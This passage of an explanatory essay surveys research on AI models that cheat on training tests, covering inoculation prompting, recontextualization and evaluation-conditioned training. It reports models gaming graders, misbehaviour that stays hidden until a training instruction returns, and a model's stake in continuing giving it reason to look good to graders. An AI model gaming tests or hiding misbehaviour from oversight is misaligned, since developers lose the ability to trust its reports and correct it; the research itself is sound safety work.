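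A developer could similarly try to give a model a strong concern for the qualities the grader misses before rewarding it for the rest. But training on a score can change what the model is disposed to do, whereas m stays fixed however large the bonus. A developer also can't easily verify a model's concerns. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) provides evidence of both problems. It cites a study by Korbak and coauthors in which the effects of early training in good behavior often did not survive later training.

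Cheating may spread into other misconduct because models associate it with being a bad sort of AI. In their own experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to change a model's attitude to cheating by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then expressed that view in interviews, under challenge and when judging its own work. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of general misbehavior, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had never seen the documents, so the interviews were a poor guide to its later behavior.

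### Inoculation prompting

Adding a sentence to the training instructions worked better than the documents did. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the exploit is permitted, or even asks for it, and removes the sentence before people use the model. If the instructions already account for the cheating, training should do less to make the model inclined to cheat in general. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still cheated on the tests, but their scores for general misbehavior were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

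Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a model only on programs that cheated by returning memorized answers. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, probably because it learned the format and syntax without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much less well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated in nearly every training attempt, but almost never after the researchers removed the instruction.

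Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In a test of sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues told the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that draw out more of the bad behavior before training tend to work better, but Anthropic warns on its alignment blog that this correlation is noisy and that longer training sometimes weakens the benefit. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit in their models, but they agreed with a reader that the models had misbehaved too rarely for the result to mean much.

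A more serious limit is that the model may still have learned the behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used training data that led a model to call itself Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question about its name. After inoculation, in most runs, it seldom or never did so. When the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent, and it was often substantial even when they gave the opposite instruction. Inoculation worked better when the model trained on answers it had written itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, the model then misbehaved in 12 percent of answers when given the training instruction, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers. Harmless variants of the instruction brought out no misbehavior.

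The effect of inoculation resembles displacement in funds. A standard test misses the misbehavior because it now appears only in situations the test doesn't include. Developers who use inoculation should also test the model with instructions like those used in training.

Two related methods change how a model interprets its training without asking it to cheat. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* collects answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior, then trains the model on those answers as if the instructions had permitted misbehavior. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels each training example with the kind of evaluation that scored it, in the hope that the model will behave well when a label indicates stronger oversight. The second method has been tested only in small trials.

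In the hiring model's terms, inoculation is meant to keep m fixed while the developer applies a strong incentive. Employers have little need for this method and couldn't copy it safely, because a manager allowed to pump prices for a year would remember how well it worked.

### Ownership and dismissal

A developer could imitate a manager's stake in the fund only by making the model's score depend on how the user fares. That would be a better measure rather than a separate remedy, and it would have all the difficulties of measuring outcomes.

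The threat of dismissal doesn't influence a model that doesn't care whether it continues, and it would give a model that does care a reason to look good to its graders.

A fund company that dismisses a manager can hire someone with a different history. A developer can also remove a bad model, but repeating the same training is likely to produce another with the same habits. All of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs on the harder programming problems ended in cheating.

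Selecting among candidate models helps only as far as the test can tell honest models from cheating ones. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates, of which 10 are honest, 80 cheat in ways the test detects, and 10 cheat only in ways it can't detect. Discarding every model that fails leaves 20 and raises the honest share from 10 to 50 percent, but running the same test again won't raise it further.
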